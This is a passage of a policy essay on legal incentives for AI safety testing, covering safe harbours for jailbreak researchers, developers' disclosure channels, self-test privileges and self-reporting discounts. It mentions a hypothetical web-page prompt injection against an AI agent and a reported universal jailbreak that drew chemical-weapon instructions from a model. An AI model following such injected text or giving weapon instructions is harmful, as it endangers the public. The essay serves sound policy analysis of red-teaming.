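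The definition covers any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", which is broad enough to include jailbreaks and most dangerous-capability tests. The waiver of the terms of service should make suspensions harder to justify, but the statement neither explicitly promises to keep accounts open nor sets out an appeals process.

The promise applies only to systems owned or controlled by the company that makes it. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether hidden text on a web page can take over an AI agent that reads it. The developer's promise may be enough if she puts the text on her own page, but not if she plants it on another company's site, because that company hasn't promised her anything.

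HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* advises that a company should not decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith, and should not withdraw protection retroactively. It says the two sides should look to established practice if they disagree. This is better than leaving the decision to the company, but the guidance does not provide an arbitrator.

HackerOne applies its older safe harbour for ordinary software to new programmes by default, but companies must opt in to the AI version. Adopters receive a badge on their programme page. The launch announcement named Anthropic, Goldman Sachs and others as HackerOne customers but named no company that had adopted the AI safe harbour. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had generally kept tighter control over outside research.

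### What five developers offer

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) provides the most useful recent comparison. Rich Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks as an individual, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers before release, so they write from experience but also have an interest in the outcome. The table combines their account with the 2024 review and the companies' policies.

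| Developer | Promise not to sue | Where an outsider can report a jailbreak | Conditions or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Extended in 2024 to some model safety research | Private campaigns, by application | Non-disclosure agreement covers all findings |
| Anthropic | Security research; Anthropic alone judges good faith | An email address, a private programme for biological risks, and an open channel for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Private programme requires consent to publish; cyber channel requires coordination on timing |
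| Google | At most security research in 2024 | Feedback button or legal complaint form inside the product | No acknowledgement of feedback and no way to follow it up |
| Meta | Security research in 2024; Meta alone judged good faith | No dedicated route | Bounty limited to privacy and security flaws |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Outside the 2024 review | An email address | Only an automated reply to one serious report |

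All five exclude jailbreaks from their general programmes for reporting flaws. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public programme for reporting abuse and safety risks that do not count as security flaws. It excludes jailbreaks, and OpenAI instead invites researchers to apply to occasional private campaigns on particular harms. Google's bounty accepted several kinds of attack on models but not jailbreaks, according to Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025). Google argues that jailbreaks need long-term work by several kinds of specialist, so a programme for reporting individual flaws is unsuitable. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because a few examples are sometimes enough for a developer to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

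Under the policy it published on HackerOne in May 2026, Anthropic will generally presume good faith if a researcher follows its rules, and it does not restrict reporting similar flaws to other companies. But it keeps "final and sole discretion" over good faith, and researchers must wait for its written confirmation before publishing. Anthropic also invites people to email it about jailbreaks, but the same policy places them out of scope. A researcher who reports one therefore cannot be sure that the company's promise not to sue applies to her, and the policy does not mention keeping her account open.

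The private programmes admit few researchers and restrict what they may say. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic's covers even jailbreaks that it has already fixed. Confidentiality protects the public until a jailbreak is fixed, but afterwards it mainly protects the company's reputation, at least if researchers leave out the dangerous output when they publish. It may also stop them from warning another developer whose model has the same weakness.

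Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks works differently. Anyone can use it without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish their findings once the timing is settled, and tell other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to pressure from the US government, which had reportedly forced Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 over its cyber abilities. That is plausible, though Anthropic may also think that instructions for biological weapons need stricter secrecy.

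A contact address for reporting flaws does not guarantee that the company will fix them. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety team about a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request. He included partly redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a highly destructive chemical weapon, but received only an automated response. xAI may have investigated without telling him, but a researcher who hears nothing has little reason to report the next flaw privately.

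### What governments have done

The US Justice Department changed its policy in 2022, telling federal prosecutors not to bring computer-misuse charges over good-faith security research. The department defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to improve security.

That wording fits some AI tests better than others. A jailbreak gets past a safeguard, so a researcher could reasonably call it a security flaw. It is harder to describe testing how well a model plans a biological attack, or whether it treats job applicants unfairly, as a search for security flaws. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research, and her company has asked the department for guidance. Even where the policy applies,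 it does not stop a developer from suing or a state prosecutor from bringing charges.

Every three years, the US Copyright Office considers exemptions from section 1201 of US copyright law. Researchers asked for one covering the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the federal agency the Office must consult, supported them. But the Librarian of Congress rejected the request in October 2024 on the Office's advice.

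According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, the main reason for the refusal was that Shira Perlmutter, then head of the Copyright Office, concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their platforms and not from section 1201. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* says the decision also rested on a lack of evidence that the section significantly deterred testing. The refusal was less harmful than it sounds because, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* points out, the Office also made clear that common AI research techniques do not by themselves violate section 1201.

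Perlmutter's reasoning seems right, and it supports protecting researchers' accounts first. An exemption would have removed a legal risk that was probably small, while leaving companies free to suspend those accounts. Researchers can ask for an exemption again in the proceeding due to finish in 2027, but they will need better evidence that the copyright law prevents tests.

The European Union has gone furthest. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) found that the AI Act requires red teaming but does not set minimum conditions for outside access. The Act's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in final form in July 2025, partly fills that gap. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, including versions with the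 fewest safeguards. They must also use qualified external evaluators before release, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they search and find nobody suitable.

Signatories promise not to retaliate legally or technically against evaluators for testing models after release or for publishing the results. The code therefore contains both of the safe harbours that Longpre and colleagues wanted. Evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

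OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, and xAI has signed its safety chapter, but Meta has refused. The promise is stronger than a policy the company can rewrite at will, because a signatory that breaks it would find it harder to use the code as proof that it complies with the Act. Its main weakness is that developers choose the evaluators, using criteria they write and publish, so a student who finds a jailbreak on her own gets no protection.

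### Evidence from software security

Software companies once threatened many of the people who reported flaws to them, but most large ones now publish policies inviting reports. This shift is the best available evidence on whether legal promises matter, though their effect is hard to separate from the effects of other changes.

In a survey the NTIA published in 2016, 60% of security researchers said the threat of legal action might keep them from working with a company to disclose a flaw. But 92% said they generally took part in some form of coordinated disclosure, so most were reporting flaws despite that threat. The respondents were volunteers describing their own attitudes, and they would not have included people whom the law had scared away from the field.

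Researchers have reported many security flaws to US government agencies that gave them permission to test. The Defense Department began inviting reports about its public websites in November 2016 and promised not to take legal action against people who followed the rules. By March 2024 it had received 50,000 reports. In 2020 the federal government ordered civilian agencies to adopt similar policies. By the end of 2022, researchers had sent these agencies more than 1,300 valid reports through a shared reporting platform, and the agencies had fixed over 1,100 of the flaws.

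Many of those repairs would probably not have happened as soon without the programmes. But the government created a place to send reports at the same time as it promised not to prosecute, and having somewhere to send reports may have mattered more than the promise. More and more people were also looking for flaws, and better software made the search easier.

Payment also makes it hard to isolate the effect of legal protection in company programmes. OpenAI's security bounty rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The programme offered both money and legal protection, so it is impossible to tell from the total how many researchers would have come forward for either alone.

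HackerOne's AI safe harbour could produce better evidence on whether safe harbours increase reporting. Companies will adopt it at different times, and many already have a working programme with fixed rewards. If reports of serious model flaws rose after each company adopted the safe harbour, but did not rise at similar companies without it, the safe harbour would be a likely cause. Researchers would also need to count how many flaws companies repair, since a company could receive many more reports and act on few of them.

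### Whether the protection would shelter misuse

Developers have a serious objection to protecting researchers' accounts. They can't easily tell a researcher asking for nerve-agent instructions from a criminal doing the same, and a criminal can claim to be a researcher.

Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on a later judgement of what the person did. Someone who used the instructions, sold the jailbreak or broke the law would lose protection. This is a good answer for lawsuits, because a court can examine the facts before deciding. It is much weaker for account suspensions, because a developer may need to act within minutes and cannot take back instructions the model has already given.

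Account suspension is also a safeguard. Suppose a model's filters fail once in every thousand independent attempts at a dangerous request. An attacker who loses the account after 50 attempts has about a 5% chance of success, compared with about 95% for one whose account is protected and who makes 3,000 attempts. A promise never to suspend anyone who claims to be doing research would therefore help attackers considerably.

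Registration reduces this danger. A developer could protect only accounts whose owners had identified themselves and described the planned tests, and a university could check this information. Security programmes already work partly this way. Anthropic requires participants in its bounty to use a HackerOne email address and to label their requests with their HackerOne name. The developer can then watch the account closely without closing it. Rules of engagement can also limit the harm from a successful test, for example by requiring researchers to stop once they have shown that a safeguard fails, before they collect a complete set of instructions.

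Registration is also more practical than relying on appeals, because it identifies researchers' accounts in advance. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* records 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025, or nearly 8,000 a day. If one in 10,000 belonged to a good-faith researcher, reviewers would have to find 145 accounts among all those bans.

Delaying publication reduces the risk that criminals will learn a working attack from a report before the developer has fixed the flaw. The confidentiality period must be long enough for a repair but must also end, or a developer could keep the flaw secret by never repairing it. When a flaw involves biological or chemical weapons, a researcher might have to withhold the harmful output permanently and publish only the type of weakness and how long the repair took.

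Registration would exclude some people, particularly those who find a flaw by accident or want to stay anonymous. A promise not to sue could still protect them, and it would not help an attacker make more attempts. Developers could therefore offer legal protection to anyone who follows the rules, and reserve account protection for researchers whom they or an independent body have checked.

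## Keeping test results out of court

Outside researchers usually want to publish their findings, but developers tend to keep their own results private unless forced to disclose them. Wagner's "penalty for knowledge" is largely the risk that a plaintiff will obtain and use a bad result. Some legislatures have tried to remove that risk with a self-test privilege, which lets an organization stop regulators and litigants from obtaining or using the results of its own compliance tests.

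### How a test report becomes evidence

In an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. A victim's lawyers might ask a developer for the results of every test of a model's ability to help with weapons. The developer's lawyers search its files, hand over what they find, and list anything they withhold as privileged. The victim's lawyers can then question the engineers under oath. The rule against hearsay rarely keeps an internal report from the jury, because what employees write about their work can generally be used as evidence against their employer.

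Courts can order broad discovery. In one copyright case, a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations, including those that did not involve the plaintiffs' works (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*). Litigants can also obtain evidence from other cases. In May 2026, a court made OpenAI give authors and news organisations three executives' testimony from Elon Musk's separate lawsuit (Weld, 2026, *OpenAI Must Produce Musk Case Depos In NY Copyright MDL*).

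Regulators can demand documents without suing, as the Federal Trade Commission did with OpenAI and Anthropic in October. Congressional committees can too, and they dispute how far ordinary privileges bind them. King & Spalding's *Quite a Privilege* quotes a July 2026 letter in which a House committee claimed such privileges "do not automatically limit" its access to information. That same month, a federal appeals court reaffirmed that common-law privileges apply to congressional subpoenas, as Baker McKenzie's *United States court reinforces duty to respond to congressional subpoenas* (2026) explains.

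Results can also leak. The magazine WIRED obtained internal documents about Meta's tests of rivals' chatbots, including a round of more than 45,000 prompts in August 2025, according to The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI*. A privilege might keep leaked results out of a lawsuit, but it can't undo the publicity.

### AI tests that plaintiffs have used

New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta is the clearest case so far. The state accused the company of failing to disclose the dangers of child sexual exploitation on its platforms. The state's expert witness, the computer scientist Damon McCoy, cited internal tests in which Meta's chatbots violated content policies up to 67% of the time, according to NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*. He also used internal documents to argue that Meta had released its chatbot features without proper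 testing (Hughes, 2026, *Meta 'shipped' products without proper testing, expert says in New Mexico trial*). The jury found against Meta in the spring of 2026.

The case covered much more than chatbots, so nobody can tell how far the tests influenced the verdict. But Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) indicates that at least some of the results concerned a product Meta had not released. Testing before release is what safety advocates want companies to do, and other companies' lawyers will have noticed that the results ended up in court.

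Plaintiffs also use a lack of testing against developers. Florida's complaint alleges that OpenAI gave GPT-4o a one-week safety evaluation when it needed months, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* reports that private plaintiffs make the same claim, and that by June 2026 OpenAI faced at least 18 related lawsuits in a coordinated California proceeding. Eight more state attorneys general sued the company in October, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

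No court has yet accepted the allegations about GPT-4o, but they weaken the argument that a developer is legally safe if it doesn't know its model's risks, at least for familiar kinds of harm to users.

### What lawyers can already protect

Lawyer–client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain or give legal advice, but not the underlying facts. If a lawyer writes a memo on whether a test result creates a duty to warn, the developer can withhold the memo, but it can't withhold the result just because it sent the lawyer a copy.

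American courts also protect some material that a party prepares because it expects a lawsuit. A test that a developer runs before every release would probably not qualify, since the developer would run it even if it did not expect a lawsuit. Even when material qualifies, a court can order a party to hand over the factual parts if the other side has a strong need for them.

Companies sometimes put lawyers in charge of an investigation to strengthen their claim to keep the findings secret. In Facebook (2021), the company argued that Massachusetts could not obtain the findings of an inquiry its outside lawyers had designed after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy misused data from millions of accounts. The state's highest court agreed that the company had prepared much of the material for litigation, but decided that the attorney general's need for the facts was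 strong enough to justify disclosure. A company that runs tests through lawyers also has to limit who sees the results to keep the privilege, which may exclude the engineers who could fix a fault.

A developer can lose the privilege by citing its good intentions as a defence. In the copyright litigation, OpenAI denied that it had wilfully infringed copyright. According to Legal Reader's *OpenAI Ordered to Share Documents in Copyright Lawsuit*, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ruled that OpenAI had made its state of mind an issue and so could not withhold its lawyers' communications about why it had deleted two sets of pirated books. A developer that told a jury it honestly believed its model was safe might face the same argument.

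Courts disagree about what happens when lawyers try to influence the research itself. The D.C. Superior Court's October 2025 *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* concerned four documents in which Meta's researchers discussed legal advice to "remove", "block" or "limit" research on teenagers. Judge Yvonne Williams applied the crime-fraud exception, which removes the privilege from advice that a client seeks to commit a crime, a fraud or similar misconduct. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had acted on such advice, but did not decide whether it had.

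Two California courts then reached the opposite conclusion about the same documents (U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States*, 2026). The brief argues for business interests, but *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Field, 2026) independently reported the federal ruling. The federal court found no evidence that Meta had destroyed the original research. The state court held that the privilege covers advice about the direction of future research and whether to publish it, unless the company destroys or conceals evidence. In July 2026 the District of Columbia's highest court declined to overturn Williams' order because it saw no "clear and indisputable error" (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026).

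Oddly, the state court's approach protects a lawyer's advice not to test an AI model better than it protects test results. The advice stays secret, although the other side can still point out that the developer ran no test. If the developer runs the test, the other side can usually obtain the result.

### Later repairs and self-criticism

Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff can't use a repair made after an injury to prove that the defendant was at fault. The aim is to avoid discouraging repairs. Most states have a similar rule.

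Suppose a developer tests a model in January, a criminal uses the model to hurt people in March, and the developer adds a filter in April and writes a report on the failure in May. The rule bars plaintiffs from using the April filter to prove fault. It doesn't apply to the January test, which came before the harm. Most federal courts would not apply it to the May report either, because investigating a fault is different from repairing it. The rule limits only what plaintiffs can use the evidence to prove at trial, so they can still obtain all of these documents in discovery.

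Developers might get more help from a privilege for self-critical analysis, if courts accepted it. In 1970 a federal court in Washington refused to make a hospital hand over minutes of meetings at which staff reviewed patients' care, because doctors might stop criticising each other's work frankly. Some judges later extended the privilege to other organisations, but many rejected it. In 1992 the federal appeals court that covers California refused to apply it to routine safety reviews done before an accident, saying that companies already have good reasons to conduct them. A dangerous-capability test before release closely resembles such a review.

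### The privilege Congress gave lenders

American banks faced a similar problem in the 1990s. A bank could check whether its branches discriminated by sending in pairs of testers with matching finances, one black and one white, and comparing how staff treated them. If the test found discrimination, the bank had created evidence against itself.

In 1996 Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act to give lenders a self-test privilege. The Federal Reserve Board (1997) added the details to Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes the current rule with official commentary as *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction*.

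A self-test must meet two conditions. The lender must design and use it specifically to measure its own compliance with the Act, so a customer-satisfaction survey that happens to reveal discrimination doesn't qualify. The test must also create information that the lender could not get from its loan files or other records of credit transactions. Tests that use fictitious applicants or survey real ones meet this condition, but a statistical analysis of past loans doesn't. Data that the law requires a lender to collect don't count either, because the test must be voluntary.

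The privilege covers only tests that produce new information, which limits how much evidence it can hide. Loan files exist whether or not a bank studies them, and a regulator can analyse them itself. If the privilege covered such analysis, a bank could conceal ordinary management reports by calling them self-tests. Results from testers, by contrast, would not exist if the bank had not chosen to send testers.

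The privilege covers the results, the data behind them, drafts, and any analysis or conclusions. It doesn't cover the fact that the lender ran a test, or the test's dates, method and scope. Regulators and applicants can't obtain or use the protected material in cases under the Act. They can see it after a court has found a violation or the lender has admitted one, but only for use in deciding the penalty or remedy.

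If a self-test shows that a violation more likely than not occurred, the lender must take corrective action to keep the privilege. It has to identify the policies or practices that probably caused the violation, assess how far the problem extends, and take steps reasonably likely to remedy the cause and the effect. It must compensate any real applicant the test identified as a probable victim, but it doesn't have to search its files for others. Taking corrective action doesn't count as an admission. If someone challenges the privilege, a judge may inspect the results privately to decide whether the lender did enough.

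The lender loses the privilege if it voluntarily reveals any part of the results to an applicant, a government agency or the public. It also loses the privilege if it uses the results as a defence or fails to produce records needed to decide whether the privilege applies. It can share the results with an outside auditor or compliance consultant without losing the privilege.

### Whether lenders have relied on it

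There seems to be no public count of how many lenders have run self-tests or claimed the privilege. A successful self-test leaves little public evidence, because the lender fixes the problem and keeps the results private. This makes it hard to tell whether the law has led lenders to run tests they would otherwise have skipped.

Some lenders tested themselves without this legal protection. The proposed rule in the Federal Register (1997) would have protected earlier self-tests too, unless the lender had already disclosed part of the results or faced a discrimination case. This protection can't have caused lenders to run those earlier tests, but it may have encouraged them to correct the problems they had found.

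The rule's design gives lenders several reasons not to rely on the self-test privilege. Banks often look for discrimination by analysing their own loan data, which the privilege doesn't cover. A lender loses the privilege if it tells a regulator the results, and a plaintiff who sues only under state fair-lending law can avoid it. A lender can hire lawyers to direct the work and claim lawyer–client privilege, which, unlike the self-test privilege, doesn't require corrective action. The CFPB allows a lender to claim both, so a cautious bank might never need to depend on the self-test privilege.

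### What states learned from environmental audits

Many American states have tried a broader privilege for factories. In 1993 Oregon passed the first law protecting companies' environmental audits, and about 20 other states followed within a few years. These laws typically don't protect information that companies must collect or report anyway, and a company usually loses the protection if it doesn't promptly correct the violations it finds.

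The evidence that these laws increased auditing is weak. A 1998 study for the National Conference of State Legislatures found little sign that companies in states with the laws audited more than companies elsewhere. Many companies already audited for other reasons. In a 1995 survey by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, more than 90% of the companies that conducted audits said they did so partly to find and correct violations before government inspectors did.

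The US Environmental Protection Agency opposed the state privileges, arguing that they encouraged secrecy, and instead offered lower penalties for reported violations. Its opposition may have weakened the privileges' effect, because a state privilege doesn't bind a federal agency enforcing federal law. This makes the results a poor guide to how a federal privilege would work. But they do suggest that confidentiality adds little where inspections already give companies a reason to look for violations, and frontier developers face far fewer inspections than factories do.

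### One report under the lending rule

Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model with 80 volunteers who have some training in biology. Half use the model without its safeguards, and half use an ordinary search engine. Experts judge that 16 of the 40 people with the model produced a workable plan for making a dangerous pathogen, compared with 4 of the 40 without it. The developer concludes in its report that the model gives substantial help with a weapon. An appendix describes several suspicious requests found in customers' conversations with the developer's previous model.

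A literal copy of the lending rule wouldn't protect this report, because no American statute limits how dangerous a model's abilities may be. To protect it, a legislature would have to treat crossing the developer's own threshold as equivalent to a violation.

| Part of the record | Protected? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers' plans, experts' scores, drafts and the conclusion | Yes | The test created this information |
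| The date, the method and the number of volunteers | No | The existence and design of a test stay open |
| The appendix on customers' conversations | No | The developer already had these records |
| The same test, if the law had required it | No | The test would not be voluntary |

The last row could cause a problem in California. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, so a court might treat any test the developer promises there as legally required. Only tests beyond those promises would then be privileged. That would limit the protection to extra testing, but also give developers another reason to promise little.

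To keep the privilege, the developer would need a plan for dealing with the danger and a way to show progress. It would have to find the likely cause, such as particular training data, and work out which versions of the model had the ability. It could then remove the ability, add safeguards it had shown to work, restrict access, or withhold the model. The developer would lose the privilege if it released the model unchanged.

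The developer could also lose the protection by voluntarily disclosing its results. Publishing the 40% figure or volunteering the report to the UK's AI Security Institute or its American counterpart would count as voluntary disclosure, but giving the report to an outside company hired to audit compliance would not. If the developer later cited the report in court as proof that it had been careful, the victims could read the report too. These rules suit a bank that wants to correct a problem quietly, but they would discourage some of the most useful things that AI developers now do with their results.

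The lending privilege also applies only to cases under the lending laws. An AI privilege copied from it would keep the test report out of a regulator's case under the AI statute, but victims suing for negligence could still demand it. Injury claims are the largest legal risk, and Congress or a state legislature would have to extend the privilege to cover them.

The worked example gives a rough idea of what that extension could do. In that example, the developer tested only if its chance of being liable without a test was above 0.36. Suppose a privilege cut victims' chance of winning compensation from 100% to 40% for the harm left after a fix. Testing would then cost the developer $12 million on average instead of $18 million, and the threshold for testing would fall to 0.24. A full liability shield lowers the threshold to 0.16, but it also blocks claims by victims who have other evidence.

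### What victims and the public would lose

A privilege hides the results of tests that developers would have run anyway, as well as those it encourages. If a company would run seven tests without the privilege and ten with it, victims lose access to seven sets of results in return for three extra tests. The privilege may still be worthwhile if the extra tests prevent serious harm, but the weak evidence from environmental audits is a reason to doubt that it would lead to many more tests.

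Keeping test results out of court could severely harm victims' cases where a model helped someone build a weapon, because the developer's test may be their only evidence that the model made a difference. The public would also lose information, because journalists, legislators and other developers often learn about a danger through litigation. A developer could also reveal its good results while keeping the bad ones privileged.

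Courts can remove hazardous details from evidence, which weakens the argument that dangerous information justifies secrecy. In December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's attempt to keep ChatGPT conversations with the Tumbler Ridge school shooter under seal. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that she let the company black out instructions for making explosives and other weapons, along with one name. A court could do the same with the volunteers' plans and leave the 40% figure visible.

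A better privilege would require the developer to give the full report to a regulator promptly, but would stop both the regulator and victims from using it to prove a claim for fines or damages. The regulator could use it to order repairs and warn other developers. Victims could still rely on the model itself, customer records, independent tests and evidence that the developer had failed to act. American banking law already does part of this by letting a bank that gives privileged documents to its regulator withhold them from private litigants.

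This would answer much of the objection made on the public's behalf, if the regulator had enough experts to understand the reports and published at least a summary of the dangers. Victims would still lose some evidence. A legislature could reduce that loss by ending the privilege when a developer fails to fix a serious danger, or by letting a judge release the results when victims cannot otherwise prove causation. The second exception would help victims most in the cases developers fear most, so it would also remove much of developers' reason to test.

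Compulsory disclosure could also make a costly delay to the model's release more likely, because the regulator would learn of the danger at once. Some developers would therefore still decide not to run the test.

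## Lower penalties for developers that find, report and fix a problem

A self-test privilege lets a company keep a bad result private while it repairs the fault. Many regulators instead reward self-disclosure by lowering the penalty for a company that reports its own violation before they find it. The regulator learns of the danger and victims can still sue, but the company reduces only its fines and risk of prosecution, which are a small part of what a frontier developer has to fear from a bad result.

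### When a violator will report itself

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) gives the standard economic account of self-reporting. A company that has broken a rule can report itself and pay a reduced penalty for certain, or keep quiet and risk the full one. It will report if the reduced penalty is no more than the full penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. With a full penalty of $1 million and a 10% chance of getting caught, it will report if the reduced penalty is $100,000 or less.

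Setting the reduced penalty at $100,000 leaves the company's incentive to obey the rule unchanged, because a violator expects to pay the same amount either way. The regulator saves money because it need not investigate companies that have confessed. A cautious company also benefits, because it pays a known sum instead of risking a larger one. A larger discount weakens the incentive to obey. If the reduced penalty were $20,000, a company thinking of breaking the rule would expect to pay $20,000 instead of $100,000.

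Reporting also leads to legal fees, staff time and delay. Suppose these cost the company $200,000, and that it would bear the same costs if the regulator caught it. The table shows the highest reduced penalty at which the company would still report, when the full penalty is $1 million.

| Chance of getting caught | If reporting has no other cost | If reporting costs another $200,000 |
|---|---|---|
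| 50% | $500,000 | $400,000 |
| 20% | $200,000 | $40,000 |
| 10% | $100,000 | Will not report, even if the regulator waives the whole penalty |
| 1% | $10,000 | Will not report, even if the regulator waives the whole penalty |

With these extra costs, a full waiver stops working once the chance of detection falls below one in six. To offer more, the regulator would have to pay companies to confess. It could instead raise the penalty for companies that stay silent, but at a 1% chance of detection that penalty would have to be almost $20 million. Similarly, in Kaplow and Shavell's model, the best penalty for silent violators is the largest one they can pay.

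California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is so low that a discount would give developers little incentive to report. A discount could matter more under the EU AI Act, where a 1% chance of a €300 million fine is an expected cost of €3 million. Article 99 of the Act requires national authorities to consider whether a company reported its own violation when they set a fine. Article 101, which governs fines for general-purpose models, doesn't list self-reporting as a factor. The European Commission could probably still consider it, but a frontier developer can't count on a particular reduction.

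### Rewarding the report or the search

Kaplow and Shavell assume that violators know what they have done. This is true of a developer that promised forty intrusion exercises and ran ten, but a developer whose model may have crossed a threshold has to test the model to find out.

Suppose the chance of detection is 50% and the regulator waives the whole penalty for companies that report. Using the costs in the table, a company that knows about a violation expects to pay $600,000 if it stays silent and $200,000 if it reports, so it reports. Another company thinks there is a one in five chance that it has a violation. If it doesn't search, it expects to pay $120,000. If it searches, it expects to pay $40,000 for reporting, plus the cost of the search. It will therefore search only if the search costs less than $80,000, so it would not run the $5 million test in the earlier worked example.

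The same waiver is worth $400,000 to a company that already knows about its violation and at most $80,000 to one deciding whether to look for violations. A discount for reporting can therefore lead companies to report many violations they already know about without leading them to run many new tests.

A legislature could reward the search more directly by raising the penalty for companies that never looked. If the penalty in the example were five times higher for those companies, a search would be worth up to $480,000. The law could instead reduce the penalty for a company that tested competently and missed the fault. The economists Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico analysed this problem in a 2000 article on environmental self-auditing, where companies need one incentive to test for violations and another to comply with the rules.

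Both methods require the regulator to judge whether a search was any good, which is difficult for AI models.

### Texas's defence for violations found by testing

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since January 2026, gives companies a defence if they discover their own violations through feedback, testing (including red teaming), an internal review, or following state agencies' guidelines.

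Internal review counts only if the company substantially complies with the generative AI profile from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or with another recognised framework. NIST is a federal agency, and its guidance on managing AI risk is voluntary. DLA Piper (2025) treats compliance with the framework as a separate safe harbour, but Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* treats it as a condition of the internal-review route, which fits the law's wording better. A company that finds a violation by red teaming doesn't have to follow any framework.

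The defence also does not expressly require the company to report or fix the violation. Read literally, it would protect a company that found a violation by testing and then ignored it. A court might reject that reading, but the legislature could easily have prevented it by adding "and cures".

A separate provision of the Act requires the attorney general to give a company written notice and wait 60 days before suing. The attorney general can't sue if, within that time, the company fixes the violation, documents how it did so, and changes its policies to prevent another.

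This right to cure weakens the incentive to look for violations, because a company can avoid paying for a search, wait for the attorney general's notice, and then make the repair without penalty. For a violation that a company can fix in 60 days, the full penalty is effectively zero, so reducing it adds no incentive.

The testing defence could matter more for violations that a company can't cure, which carry penalties of $80,000 to $200,000. Even then, testing has a legal drawback, because a company that tests thoroughly will have more to hand over to the attorney general. After a consumer complaint, the attorney general can demand to know the measures a company uses to evaluate its system and the limitations it knows about.

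The Act barely covers catastrophic risks. *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation* (Ferraro and Saber, 2025) describes it as prohibiting only a few intentional harms. For example, a developer may not build a system with the aim of encouraging violence or crime. But a developer doesn't break the Act if its general-purpose model turns out to be good at designing pathogens, and it isn't liable when someone else uses its system for a prohibited purpose. The attorney general also can't seek penalties over a system that the developer hasn't deployed, so tests before release already carry little risk under the Act.

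The testing defence is rather odd given the focus on intent, because a company usually knows what it intended without red-teaming its system. The defence might help a company that discovers an employee or supplier deliberately built something illegal into the system.

### Colorado's defence and its replacement

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) contained a stricter version. A company had an affirmative defence if it discovered a violation through red teaming, internal review or user feedback it encouraged, and then fixed the violation. The company also had to comply with both NIST's framework and an international standard for managing AI, or with an accepted alternative. It had to prove all this, and the defence applied only when the attorney general sued.

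The bill also required businesses that used a high-risk AI system to notify the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that the system had caused discrimination. Together, these provisions came fairly close to rewarding businesses that find, report and fix a problem. But they covered only discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, so they would not have benefited a developer that found a dangerous capability in its model.

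The defence never protected anyone. The legislature postponed the law's main duties until June 2026, and enforcement was already blocked when the governor signed the law's replacement, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*. The governor signed it on 14 May, and it will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* argues that the loss of the defence matters less than it appears. That seems right, because the legislature also removed the duty to use reasonable care against discrimination.

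Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires the attorney general to give a company 60 days to fix a violation if a fix seems possible. The requirement doesn't apply to a company that violated the law knowingly or repeatedly.

The exception for knowing violations could punish companies for testing. Suppose two companies sell software for screening job applicants, and neither has warned its customers about a limitation in its software. The first company's test report describes the limitation, so the company may have violated the law knowingly and could lose its 60 days. The second company's staff have never looked for limitations, so it may not have broken the law at all, since the duty to warn covers only known limitations.

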